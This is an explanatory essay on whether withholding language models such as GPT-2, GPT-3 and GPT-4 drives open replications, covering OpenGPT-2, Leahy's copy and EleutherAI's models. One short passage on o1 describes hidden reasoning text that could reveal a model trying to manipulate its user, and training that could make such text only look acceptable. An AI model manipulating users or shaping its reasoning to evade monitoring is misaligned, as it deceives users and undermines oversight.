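# Open replications of closed language models: do they happen because models are withheld, and do they spread capability further?

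## What it means to withhold a language model

A language model is a computer program that estimates which words are likely to come next in a text. Some developers publish the models they train, while others withhold them. Since 2019 the American company OpenAI in particular has withheld several of its strongest models, citing the danger of misuse and commercial reasons. Outside groups have responded by training comparable models and putting them online. Programmers replicated GPT-2 in 2019 while OpenAI was still releasing it in stages, and the volunteer collective EleutherAI formed in 2020 to rebuild GPT-3. Meta, several Chinese companies and a publicly funded research project later published large models of their own. Several of these groups cited the withholding of models as their reason.

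Some observers conclude from this history that withholding a model to limit harm generally provokes others to build an equivalent and give it away, so the capability reaches more people than if the developer had published the model. If they are right, a cautious developer does better to publish. Testing this claim requires specifying what a developer withheld, because a model has several parts and OpenAI has withheld different ones at different times.

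### Weights, compute and the API

A language model contains a very large collection of numbers. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) describes a model as a stack of blocks, each containing layers of matrices, or grids of numbers. The designers fix the architecture, meaning the rules by which information passes from one layer to the next. The numbers come from training, in which the program predicts missing or upcoming words across an enormous body of text and adjusts its numbers to predict better. Developers then usually train the model further on narrower material, such as answers to questions. The learned numbers are called parameters or weights, two nearly interchangeable terms. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. EleutherAI expected its own version to take up between 350 and 700 gigabytes, according to VentureBeat, so the trained model would fit on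 an ordinary hard drive and could be copied like any other file.

Producing the weights is the expensive part. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and it largely determines the model's cost and quality. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the relationship as L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is compute, L is the loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts text), a and b are fitted constants, and c is the loss that remains however much compute is used. Because b is negative, the loss falls as compute grows, but each further gain takes more compute than the one before. OpenAI's researchers fitted the curve to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. A newcomer using the same methods would therefore need about the same compute to reach the same quality, while someone who has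 the weights needs only machines large enough to run them.

An API, or application programming interface, lets people send text to a model over the network and get its reply while the developer keeps the weights on its own machines. The developer can see what users send, limit how much they use, change the model or cut them off. OpenAI (2024) told the NTIA, a US government agency that was asking about open weights, that it had worked with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without OpenAI seeing them. Anyone with the weights can also train the model further and remove its safeguards, so OpenAI argued that a developer planning an open release should test what a malicious user could turn the model into.

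The same lack of control appeals to honest users. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that people can host an open model privately, adapt it to their own task, pay only for the computing, and use it without a provider being able to change or withdraw it. Some safety research also needs the weights, because an API does not expose a model's internals.

The distinction between withheld and released models is less clear in practice than in principle. Outsiders worked out the sizes of the GPT-3 models on OpenAI's API by testing them through it, and many people who could download a very large model could not run it because consumer hardware is too weak.

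### Degrees of access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) surveys releases from 2018 to 2022 and arranges them on six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access (such as through a web page), API access, downloadable, and fully open. Staged release describes a timetable more than a final state, and hosted access resembles an API in that the developer keeps the weights. Gating, where the developer approves each user, is a separate choice that can apply to an API or to a download. Five degrees of access are enough for judging what outsiders can do with a model.

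| Degree of access | What outsiders get | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Paper only | A description and selected results | All use of the model |
| API | Replies over the network, sometimes a way to tune the model | Who uses it, for what, how much, and until when |
| Weights on request | The file, once the developer approves them | The choice of first recipients, and little afterwards |
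| Open weights | The file, for anyone | The licence terms, which are hard to enforce |
| Full open source | The file, the training data and the training code | The licence terms, which are hard to enforce |

DeepMind's Gopher, which the public could only read about, sat at the top of this table. GPT-J from EleutherAI and BLOOM from the BigScience research community sat at the bottom. The middle row is the unstable one. Solaiman calls gated downloads unreliable as a technical measure, because researchers share files with colleagues and the developer cannot monitor this. Weights can leak even when a developer plans to hold them back only briefly. The weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer opened a hosted version.

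Solaiman also found that closed and limited releases became more common after GPT-2. Models with fewer than six billion parameters mostly stayed open, while large companies tended to close their more powerful ones. The survey was not exhaustive, and parameter count is only a rough measure of ability, but the pattern shows that companies across the industry were closing their models. Anyone who set out to build an open model in 2021 or 2022 was therefore reacting to this trend and not only to one company's decision.

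The vocabulary has since changed. People borrowed "open source" from software, where a programmer needs only the source code to change a program. A model's code is of little use without the weights, and the weights alone do not reveal what the developer trained them on. *AI Openness* (2025), a primer from the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, therefore treats "open-source AI" as a "misleading legacy" and concentrates on open-weight models. According to Digital Watch's *OECD links AI openness to innovation and economic growth*, a later OECD paper defines AI openness as broad public availability of weights, code, datasets, documentation, safety tools and computing resources. The analyst firm RedMonk reports that the G7 governments' 2026 text rejects a binary of open and closed in favour of four tiers, and concedes that the meaning of both "open-weight" and "open source" "remains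 contested".

A language model is closed if its developer does not release the weights, even if anyone can use the model, as with those behind ChatGPT. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, even if the training data and code stay private. Open source, in the strict sense, requires releasing the data and code too, and few of the best-known "open" models meet that standard.

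### What OpenAI withheld, and the reasons it gave

OpenAI (2020) launched its API, which ran GPT-3, as a private beta on 11 June 2020. It gave three reasons for not publishing the models. First, selling access would pay for its research, safety and policy work. Second, the models were so large and costly to run that few besides big companies could have used the weights. Third, an API made it easier to respond to misuse. OpenAI wrote that it "feels inherently safer" to start with narrow access and widen it over time than to publish a model whose access "cannot be adjusted". It contrasted this with GPT-2, whose malicious use would be hard to prevent once the weights were out.

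To guard against misuse, OpenAI required developers to pass a review before their applications went live, and said it would end access for uses such as harassment, spam and disinformation campaigns. When it described this history to the NTIA in 2024, it quoted its reasons about money and misuse but left out the one about size and cost.

Three months after launching the API, OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft, its main investor. The two companies announced the deal on the same day, 22 September 2020, but described it differently. Microsoft (2020) said that it would "exclusively license" GPT-3 to build products and strengthen its Azure cloud business. OpenAI (2020) did not use the word "exclusive" and stressed that API customers would notice no change. Neither company mentioned misuse as a reason for the licence. To outsiders, the deal looked like a further step away from openness, and it is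 harder to read as a precaution than the API was.

In March 2023, OpenAI withheld more about GPT-4 than it had about GPT-3. Its GPT-3 paper gave the model's size, though VentureBeat reported that missing details of the architecture would force EleutherAI's version to differ from the original. For GPT-4, OpenAI disclosed that the model is a Transformer, the standard design for current language models, and that it was trained on public and licensed data and then adjusted using human feedback. It left out the model's size, the hardware, the training compute, the makeup of the dataset and the training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". The loss curve described above sets GPT-4's compute to 1, so readers can see the curve's shape but not the amount of compute. OpenAI did publish many test scores, including 86.4% on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, on which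 the best earlier language model had scored 70.7% under similar conditions.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune (2023) that the secrecy was mainly due to a "competitive environment". The day after the launch, he told The Verge's James Vincent (*OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*) that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected that to change as models grew capable of serious harm. He said of OpenAI's earlier openness, "Flat out, we were wrong", and predicted that within a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing AI was unwise.

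Critics of OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4 also cited safety. Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI argued that without knowing the training data nobody could tell where the model would fail, and William Falcon of Lightning AI asked how researchers could propose fixes for a system they could not examine. Some suspected that OpenAI also feared copyright suits over the training data. OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever answered that training data "is technology" and that the company withheld it for much the same reason as the parameter count.

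Less than two years later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took nearly the opposite position. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) reports how he answered questions about openness shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek had shaken the industry with a strong model. In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, GPT-OSS.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) presented o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, on 12 September 2024. On a competition exam for strong high-school mathematicians, o1 averaged 74%, while the earlier GPT-4o had averaged 12%. With o1, OpenAI began withholding something new, the raw text of the model's reasoning, and showed users only a summary. It named user experience, competitive advantage and monitoring as factors in this decision.

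The monitoring argument is that the reasoning text could reveal, for example, a model trying to manipulate its user, but only if the developer has not trained the model to make that text look acceptable. Without that training, the text may contain things a company does not want the public to see, which explains why OpenAI might want to hide the raw text from its customers. Monitoring does not require secrecy, however, since OpenAI could read the text just as well if others could too.

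Competition better explains why companies withhold models. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the programmer Simon Willison took OpenAI's phrase "competitive advantage" to mean that the company did not want rivals training their models on o1's reasoning. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. It makes an API expose more of a model than it appears to, because any reply can be used as training data.

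OpenAI's motives for withholding its models were mixed, and the mix varied. For the GPT-3 API, it listed money first but also gave a real argument about misuse. The Microsoft licence was a business deal. For GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist ranked competition first, and his account deserves some trust because safety would have been the more flattering answer. Commercial and safety reasons also overlap, since a training recipe that helps a commercial rival would also help a reckless developer. But a company with no worries about misuse would probably still have kept GPT-4's details secret. Of OpenAI's early decisions, holding back GPT-2 was the closest to pure caution, because the company had no product to sell yet. The later cases are better evidence of how outsiders respond to closed models than of how they respond to caution.

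### The claim as three questions

The rule that closing a model for safety backfires combines several claims, and a case can support one of them while failing another. For each response to a withheld model, it helps to ask:

1. Did the withholding cause the response?
2. Did the response match what the developer had withheld?
3. Did the capability spread further than it would have under open release?

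A group's stated motives are incomplete evidence of why it replicated a closed model. Protest against a secretive company makes an appealing founding story, but there are many other reasons to publish weights, including brand, recruiting and attracting outside developers, all of which OpenAI listed in its 2024 comment to the NTIA. A useful test of whether withholding caused a replication is whether the project would have gone ahead if the original had been free to download. A team whose only complaint was lack of access would have had little reason to train an equivalent from scratch, while one that wanted a different mix of languages, a looser licence or a reputation might have done so anyway.

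Whether a replication matched the original depends on how the match is measured. Models with the same number of parameters can differ in ability, and the GPT-4 report published scores but no design to match. Timing also matters, because a copy that arrives after the original has become outdated spreads an outdated capability. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight models, describes a popular picture of a cat-and-mouse game in which open-weight models catch up within a few months. AISI is more guarded, saying that the leading open models "have consistently trailed behind" and that the size of the gap, and whether it is closing, are unsettled.

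The comparison with open release is the hardest because the release never happened. Publishing a model's weights makes them available to everyone on the first day, which leaves little room for withholding to spread capability further. The reaction to withholding would have to produce something that release would not have, such as a better model than the one withheld, or new teams who learn to train large models and keep going. Some of those involved doubted that the choice mattered much in either direction. Connor Leahy, one of EleutherAI's founders, told VentureBeat that the falling price of convincing machine-made text would "not be meaningfully derailed whether we release a model or not". OpenAI wrote in 2024 that today's frontier capabilities "will eventually proliferate widely". If they are right, withholding delays the spread, and the value of the delay depends on whether anyone uses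 it, for instance by giving the operators of critical infrastructure early access to build defences. Their view also counts against the claim that withholding backfires, since the capability would have spread even if no closed model had provoked a replication.

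## The 2019 copies of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening passage on a familiar subject, it produced a reasonable continuation about half the time, sometimes coherent for a page or more. It also repeated itself, changed subject abruptly and occasionally described fires burning under water. OpenAI published a paper, code for generating text and a much smaller version of the model. It withheld the weights of the larger versions, the training data and the training code.

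OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, fill social media with fake or abusive posts, and automate spam and phishing. It called its decision to withhold the weights an experiment and admitted that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It wrote that some researchers could already reproduce GPT-2 and publish the result, but it expected the decision to limit how many groups could do so at first and give the field more time for discussion. Whether this worked depends on how long a good copy took to appear and what people did in the meantime.

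### From February to November

The February model had 124 million parameters, about 8% of the full size. OpenAI first counted 117 million, so older sources use that figure. The company promised to discuss its strategy again in six months but gave no date for releasing anything more. In May it adopted staged release, publishing the models from smallest to largest and studying the effects after each step. It released the 355-million-parameter version and gave the two larger ones to partners in AI and security research. In making these choices, OpenAI considered how soon others would build and publish an equivalent, and it judged that many groups could already train something like the 355-million model.

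OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version on 20 August with the post *GPT-2: 6-month follow-up* (2019). By then it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though it knew of no public release at the full size. It released the full model on 5 November with *GPT-2: 1.5B release* (2019). Other developers had published larger language models since August, but OpenAI kept to its plan to give the field one complete example of a staged release. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people rated the credibility of the 355-million model's text at 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million model's at 6.72 and the full model's at 6.91. The small increase between the last two made OpenAI more willing to release the full model.

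People had argued over the decision to withhold GPT-2 from the first day. Many language-processing academics called it a bid for publicity, since GPT-2 was mainly a larger version of a model that OpenAI had published months before. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected to how OpenAI had gone about it, especially to hinting at dangers without backing them up, but took no side on whether withholding was right.

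In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, tried to work out what withholding GPT-2 would achieve. OpenAI had trained GPT-2's predecessor on 8 graphics processors in a month, and GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so he reasoned that 80 processors should train a copy in the same time. Renting them would cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. He therefore expected a copy to take at least a couple of months. He welcomed this delay, which is similar to the warning that computer security researchers give people before publishing the details of a flaw.

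The $100,000 worried Howard, however, because it would keep out small organisations but not a foreign government trying to sway an election. He thought the only practical defence against such a campaign was to give many people the same tools. He ended without choosing a side. He also said that the hard part in technology is usually showing that something can be done. If so, OpenAI had spread much of what mattered by publishing its paper and samples, whatever it did with the weights.

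The fullest defence of OpenAI came from Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). He worried most about astroturfing, or faked popular support, because GPT-2 could write endless short comments that all looked different. Yet he expected a copy to appear online within a few months, perhaps from a group acting out of spite towards OpenAI. He also conceded that the governments and companies with most to gain could train their own. He thought withholding the model was still useful because it would give lawmakers some time and make researchers debate publication over a model with modest stakes. Howard, who disagreed with him about much, also assumed that the delay would be short.

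### Leahy's replication

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich who had taught himself machine learning in his spare time, trained a model of GPT-2's full size and described the work in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (Leahy, 2019). He worked on it for around 200 hours, mostly in April and May, and spent 600 to 800 euros on cloud services to build the dataset, test the code and run experiments. Training was the expensive part, but he did it for free through Google's TensorFlow Research Cloud, which lends computing power to researchers. It gave him access to TPUs, chips that Google designs for machine learning. Training took about a week on a cluster that he believed was more powerful than OpenAI's.

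Leahy had to guess at much of the training method. OpenAI had not published its training code, so he did not know how it had varied the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the weights. He collected web pages from links on Reddit, as OpenAI had done, but from a later period. He also replaced OpenAI's training algorithm with one that used less memory, because the original needed more than his chips had.

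On 6 June 2019, Leahy announced that he would release his full-size model on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to", and he asked readers to send him arguments that he was wrong. He had already released two smaller models, one of them slightly larger than anything OpenAI had published by then. On 13 June, he announced in a post called *The Hacker Learns to Trust* that he would keep the full-size model to himself. He had changed his mind after talking with OpenAI and other researchers.

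On the same day he published an evaluation of the model using perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text. It is calculated from the probability the model gave to each actual next word in a passage. For N words with probabilities p₁ to p_N, perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ), the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 10 means that the model predicted as well, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. People score roughly 1 to 2 on LAMBADA, a test of guessing words that depend on a long stretch of earlier text.

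The table sets the scores in Leahy's *Addendum* (2019) beside the earlier records that OpenAI listed in February.

| Test (perplexity) | Best model before GPT-2 | GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 39.14 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 99 | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Tree Bank | 46.54 | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy's copy did worse on all three tests than GPT-2 and the models that had held the records before it. He doubted that it was even as dangerous as the small version OpenAI had released in February. His first announcement had suggested otherwise because he had made beginner's mistakes, letting training data leak into the test data and taking his published samples from a version about halfway through training. He wrote that he had got "cold feet" once he realised what he might have, and had acted rashly. OpenAI helped him to measure the model properly.

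Leahy still declined to publish the model. He believed he had found the faults in his setup and that they were easy to fix, so someone else could use the weights as a shortcut to a stronger model. He also wrote that release would undermine his message, and that his main arguments did not depend on how powerful the model was. These remarks and the title of his other post suggest that he cared mainly about whether developers could trust one another to respect a decision to withhold a model.

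Leahy's scores do not prove that one student could undo OpenAI's precaution, though commentators often cite him as proof. He had as much hardware as OpenAI and closely followed the design in its paper, but his model was still much worse than GPT-2. He blamed differences in his training setup, so OpenAI had slowed him down by keeping its training code private, though he expected to need only small corrections to catch up.

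### OpenGPT-2

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, came much closer. In *OpenGPT-2* (2019), they and their colleagues published a 1.5-billion-parameter model that anyone could download. It appeared between OpenAI's release on 20 August and 29 August, when MIT Technology Review quoted Cohen on it in *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). The public therefore had a full-size copy about six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2 and about ten weeks before OpenAI released the original.

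The students saved much work by starting from Grover, a model that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built to write and detect fake news. They adapted Grover's code to GPT-2's training objective and left most of its settings unchanged. To rebuild the training data, they gathered web links that had received more than three upvotes on Reddit, extracted the text, and kept only English pages. They removed Wikipedia, which many tests draw on, along with near-duplicates and very short documents. OpenAI had explained little about how it cleaned its data, so they could not check whether their rules matched. They also tried several times to ask OpenAI about the model and its evaluation, without success.

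The students valued the computing at about $50,000 in cloud prices, the figure Howard had guessed the day after GPT-2 appeared. Google donated it through the programme that had also supported Leahy. By the students' own measurements, the finished model, OpenGPT-2, had similar perplexities to GPT-2 on most of the datasets they tried. Similar perplexity does not guarantee similar results on everything else, but OpenGPT-2 was a far better copy than Leahy's.

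From this the students argued that OpenAI's strategy could not work. They wrote that delay protects the public only if replication is hard and requires special knowledge, but two people with no experience of language modelling had managed it, and an "overwhelming number" of others could do the same. Chip Huyen, an engineer at the chipmaker Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that staged release was not particularly useful here because the work was so easy to replicate, though she thought it might set a useful precedent.

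The students were right that any organisation with $50,000 and some patience could replicate GPT-2, and OpenAI's count of more than five replications supports them. But they overstated how easy it was for individuals. They had free computing from Google, the code for another laboratory's model, Grover, and a text encoder that OpenAI had published with its small models. Leahy had much the same hardware without Grover's code and produced a poor model. Easy replication limits how long a delay can last, in this case to about six months, but it doesn't make the delay worthless.

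The students also argued that defenders needed the model because a large language model is the best tool for detecting text that such models write. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 therefore slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. OpenAI's tests partly support him. A detector trained on the output of small models performed poorly on text from larger ones, and training on the largest model's output improved its accuracy.

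But in May OpenAI had already published about 250,000 samples of text from each of the four models at each setting it used, including the two models it had not released, so that outsiders could build detectors without the weights. Researchers could not use the samples to study how a model would write after further training on new material. That required the weights, and until August only OpenAI's partners had those of the larger models.

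### What OpenAI did with the time

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) is OpenAI's account of the nine months, updated for the final release. Four partner institutions studied the unreleased models, each under a legal agreement negotiated with OpenAI. They could not share the models or use them commercially, and had to send OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it to a publisher.

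The partners tested some of OpenAI's guesses. The Cornell researchers found that readers often explained away factual mistakes if a story seemed plausible, which helps to explain why the larger models gained so little in credibility. A centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on propaganda from four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. The resulting models wrote text consistent with each ideology, and the further training made their output much harder for Grover to detect.

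OpenAI meanwhile watched public forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate campaigns. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2 but no sign that they had written code to do so. Those people showed little technical understanding, and their interest had declined by mid-May. OpenAI attributed the discussion to the press coverage that followed its announcement, so the publicity around the withheld model had probably attracted some of the people it worried about. Solaiman and colleagues did not treat this monitoring as conclusive, because criminal groups and states do not plan in public. OpenAI also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

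The report also described how other developers responded, some of them with caution. The team behind Grover released its models in stages and discussed the risks with OpenAI and others beforehand. Hugging Face, a company that distributes language models and tools, decided not to release some of its own models. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, released only a version equivalent in size to the models already public. Leahy also held back a model because he was persuaded by an argument.

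These examples are evidence against the idea that withholding a model simply provokes defiance. They also show how loosely coordinated the caution was. OpenAI usually could not find out how far other replication efforts had got, and a few cautious laboratories could not stop two students from putting a full-size model online.

After describing GPT-2 and releasing its smaller versions, OpenAI conceded that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy, because motivated actors could replicate the results even if it never released the full model. This was close to what the students had argued in August. The two sides still disagreed about whether the earlier months of delay had been worthwhile. OpenAI could list partnerships, detection research and a fuller picture of the risks. But neither OpenAI nor anyone else could name an attack that the delay had prevented, since so little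 misuse was found after each release.

### Clark's second thoughts

Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and a signatory of the February post, later changed his view of it. He looked back on it after five years in issue 375 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (Clark, 2024), by which time he worked for the rival developer Anthropic. He wrote that every misuse OpenAI had listed did happen, but mostly with much better systems released far later, and with less serious effects than he had expected. The most disruptive use was probably one OpenAI had not listed, the mass production of low-grade text to make money online.

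Clark thought OpenAI's mistake was to imagine what a group as skilled as itself would do with GPT-2. Few such groups exist, and abuse spread widely only once simple products such as ChatGPT gave everyone access to capable models. He also wished that OpenAI had run more experiments to back up its warnings. It had tested how people judged machine-written news, but not its claim that GPT-2 would help people impersonate others.

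Clark also doubted that anyone could have contained the technology. He put the cost of training GPT-2 at about $50,000 in 2019 and about $250 in 2024. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the 2024 cost at only $20. Clark concluded that nobody can control a technology whose price falls more than a hundredfold in five years. That is a strong argument against permanent secrecy, but OpenAI sought a delay of months, during which a full-size training run still cost tens of thousands of dollars.

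Clark's remarks on the reaction partly support the claim that withholding backfires. He believed that slow release had "spurred a greater interest" in building and publishing models of GPT-2's class, and he suspected that an open release would have led to fewer replications because fewer people would have wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. His opinion deserves weight because he helped make the decision and knew many of the people who objected to it, but it is still a suspicion about something that did not happen.

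The three examples he gave support it unevenly. OpenGPT-2 fits well, since its makers said they built it because OpenAI had not released the largest model. Grover fits badly, because OpenAI had praised its developers in 2019 for following OpenAI's cautious approach. The software company Salesforce had its own reason to build the third, CTRL, which was to give users more control over what the model wrote. It published CTRL with an analysis of how such models might affect society.

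Even if Clark is right that open release would have produced fewer copies, it would have spread the capability sooner. The full model would have been online in February 2019, and OpenGPT-2 would have had no purpose. Instead, the public waited until late August for an equivalent. Withholding probably caused at least one replication, but that copy added little by the time it appeared, because OpenAI had just released a model that readers found almost as credible.

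OpenAI released GPT-2's code and weights in November 2019 but never its full training dataset, and the students had published their reconstruction of it as OpenWebText. Facebook used OpenWebText in developing RoBERTa, a language model that OpenAI then used to build a detector for GPT-2's text. Brown University's *AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023) reported about 1.2 million downloads in February 2023, the most of any of the 20,000 datasets on Hugging Face. A download count exaggerates the number of users, since one person or program can download the same file many times. Gokaslan attributed the dataset's popularity to OpenAI's decision to keep the original private. That explanation is convincing in this case because researchers who wanted GPT-2's training data had no official version to use.

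The copies also had a lasting effect on the people who made them. Leahy had learned to train large models and had decided not to publish one. The following year he helped found EleutherAI.

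## EleutherAI and the attempt to rebuild GPT-3

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 on 28 May 2020. According to the 2022 essay *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, the paper was met with "no fanfare and much scoffing", because training a model more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2 seemed an absurd way to get moderately better test scores. A few hobbyists on a chat server disagreed with the critics.

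The server ran on Discord, a chat service. Leahy had come across a paper that made training very large models look almost feasible. He joked about trying it, and another member took him seriously. In July 2020 Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded a separate server for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 and publish the result. They first called it LibreAI and soon renamed it EleutherAI, after the Greek word for liberty. Leahy still had access to Google's TPUs through the research programme that had supplied the computing for his copy of GPT-2. In a retrospective on its first year, EleutherAI (2021) wrote that the founders had not expected to get very far but had little else to do at the height of the pandemic.

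Most of the early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) explain in *EleutherAI* that the volunteers wanted the public to be able to use and examine a model of similar ability to GPT-3, so that its dangers would not stay "behind closed doors". Individual motives were more mixed. Shivanshu Purohit, an engineer, was annoyed that he had not yet got access to OpenAI's API, and Laurence Golding, a web developer, was bored. Jason Phang, a doctoral student, remembered people trying to build the next big thing because it would be fun if they managed it.

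### The Pile, GPT-Neo and GPT-J

OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training data, so the volunteers spent months collecting their own. They published a paper on their dataset, the Pile, on New Year's Day 2021. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) describes it as more than 825 gibibytes of text from 22 sources, including medical papers, court opinions, patents, film subtitles, computer code and the emails of the failed energy company Enron. One of the web sources, OpenWebText2, followed the same idea as the Brown students' copy of GPT-2's data. GPT-3's training text came from web pages, books and Wikipedia, so the Pile was a different mixture. Black and colleagues called the data the biggest unknown in any comparison between their model and GPT-3.

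The day after the Pile paper appeared, EleutherAI announced a deal with CoreWeave, a cloud computing company. CoreWeave would supply the graphics processors (GPUs) to train a model on the scale of GPT-3. In return, EleutherAI would publicly thank the company, distil the model into a smaller one that was easier to run, and publish the weights. No money changed hands. Stella Biderman, one of the project's leaders, told members that CoreWeave liked open-source code and the idea of "breaking Microsoft's monopoly". Microsoft had announced its exclusive licence to GPT-3 a little over three months before. OpenAI and Microsoft had thus given a smaller cloud company a business reason to support an open GPT-3. Google's research programme had no such stake, since it lent TPUs to researchers for all kinds of projects.

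While waiting for CoreWeave's hardware, the volunteers used Google's TPUs to train two models called GPT-Neo, with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. They thought of the models as practice and left them on their hard drives for months before publishing the weights on 21 March 2021. To the volunteers' surprise, people downloaded the models more than 100,000 times from Hugging Face, and some began building on them.

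Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki used spare TPUs to train a larger model, the six-billion-parameter GPT-J-6B, and released it in June 2021. Wang reported that it did about as well as the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 and as Curie, one of the models on OpenAI's API. So a year after OpenAI launched the API, anyone could download a rough equivalent of its second-largest model, though not of the largest, which had 175 billion parameters.

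### GPT-NeoX-20B

EleutherAI's second retrospective covers mid-2021 to the end of 2022. CoreWeave's cluster was ready in the second half of 2021, with 96 Nvidia A100 GPUs, eight in each of twelve servers. Its fast internal network was new to the volunteers, who needed two weeks of trial and error to make it work. They then forgot to plan for disk space. They wanted to keep every saved copy of the partly trained model for later study, so they had to move the files by hand before the disk filled. More than once they forgot, and the run crashed.

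Black and colleagues could not practically test many settings at full size, so they started from those in the GPT-3 paper. They processed the same amount of text at each training step as OpenAI had for its 175-billion-parameter model, and set the learning rate between those of OpenAI's 13-billion and 175-billion models. They also made changes, such as tracking word order differently and running two parts of each block in parallel for speed. A coding error gave each block two separate normalisation steps instead of a shared one, and they noticed it too late to start again. Small tests suggested that the error did no harm. They thought their settings were almost certainly no longer the best available, and perhaps never had been.

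EleutherAI had planned to finish training GPT-NeoX-20B by the end of 2021, but the model was still improving after one pass through the Pile, so they trained it on the same text again until late January. They published the weights and code on 9 February 2022. With 20 billion parameters, it was the largest model of its type that anyone could download. Open models larger than GPT-2 already existed, including one from Meta with 13 billion parameters (InfoQ, 2022).

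| Model | Released | Parameters | Source of computing | Share of GPT-3's parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | March 2021 | 1.3 and 2.7 billion | Google TPUs | up to 1/65 |
| GPT-J-6B | June 2021 | 6 billion | Google TPUs | 1/29 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 20 billion | CoreWeave GPUs | 1/9 |

The gap between GPT-NeoX-20B and GPT-3 is somewhat smaller in training compute than in parameter count. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens and GPT-NeoX-20B on more than 400 billion, so the smaller model used roughly a sixth of GPT-3's training compute.

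The gap in ability is harder to measure. GPT-NeoX-20B did better than Meta's 13-billion-parameter model on 22 of 32 tests, worse on four and about the same on six. It beat both Meta's and OpenAI's models at arithmetic, probably because the Pile contains many equations. It also gained much more than Meta's models from having five worked examples in the prompt. Black and colleagues couldn't afford to run the five-example tests on OpenAI's API, so for the knowledge exams they compared their model with scores that other researchers had published.

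Such comparisons depend heavily on how the test is graded. On MMLU, the broad exam that OpenAI later used to present GPT-4, the usual method is to check which letter, from a to d, the model gives the highest probability. EleutherAI found that comparing the probabilities of the answers' text instead raised scores by about as much as going from 6.7 billion to 175 billion parameters. Two groups that grade the same exam slightly differently can therefore get scores that differ by as much as the gap EleutherAI was trying to close.

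By February 2022, as EleutherAI's volunteers were getting close to matching the GPT-3 of 2020, OpenAI was selling a better model, InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that it had trained further to follow instructions. That spring Louis Castricato, who had worked on similar methods at EleutherAI, started a separate group called CarperAI to build open tools for this kind of training.

### The case for publishing

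By July 2021 EleutherAI had explained its policy in a post, *Why Release a Large Language Model?*, and the GPT-NeoX-20B paper later repeated and extended the post's arguments. The group agreed with OpenAI that language models could become dangerous, and its members took very seriously the possibility that the first AI to transform society would simply be a larger version of existing models. But they disagreed with OpenAI about what to do in the meantime.

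EleutherAI's main argument was that some safety research is impossible without the weights of a large model, above all interpretability research, which studies what a model computes internally. Some abilities, such as learning a task from a few examples in the prompt, become noticeable only in large models. GPT-3 had existed for about a year without a catastrophe, so the group was confident that models of its size were safe to study, and wanted researchers to do so before bigger ones became truly dangerous. This reasoning relied on OpenAI having already built GPT-3 and let people use it under supervision.

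Research did follow, though less directly than the group suggested. Black and colleagues listed seven works that the public release of earlier models had made possible. One was a 2020 analysis by the blogger nostalgebraist of how a model's guesses develop from layer to layer, which came out before EleutherAI had released anything. Another was a study of offensive material in image datasets. The list is good evidence that researchers use open models, but weaker evidence that they needed EleutherAI's.

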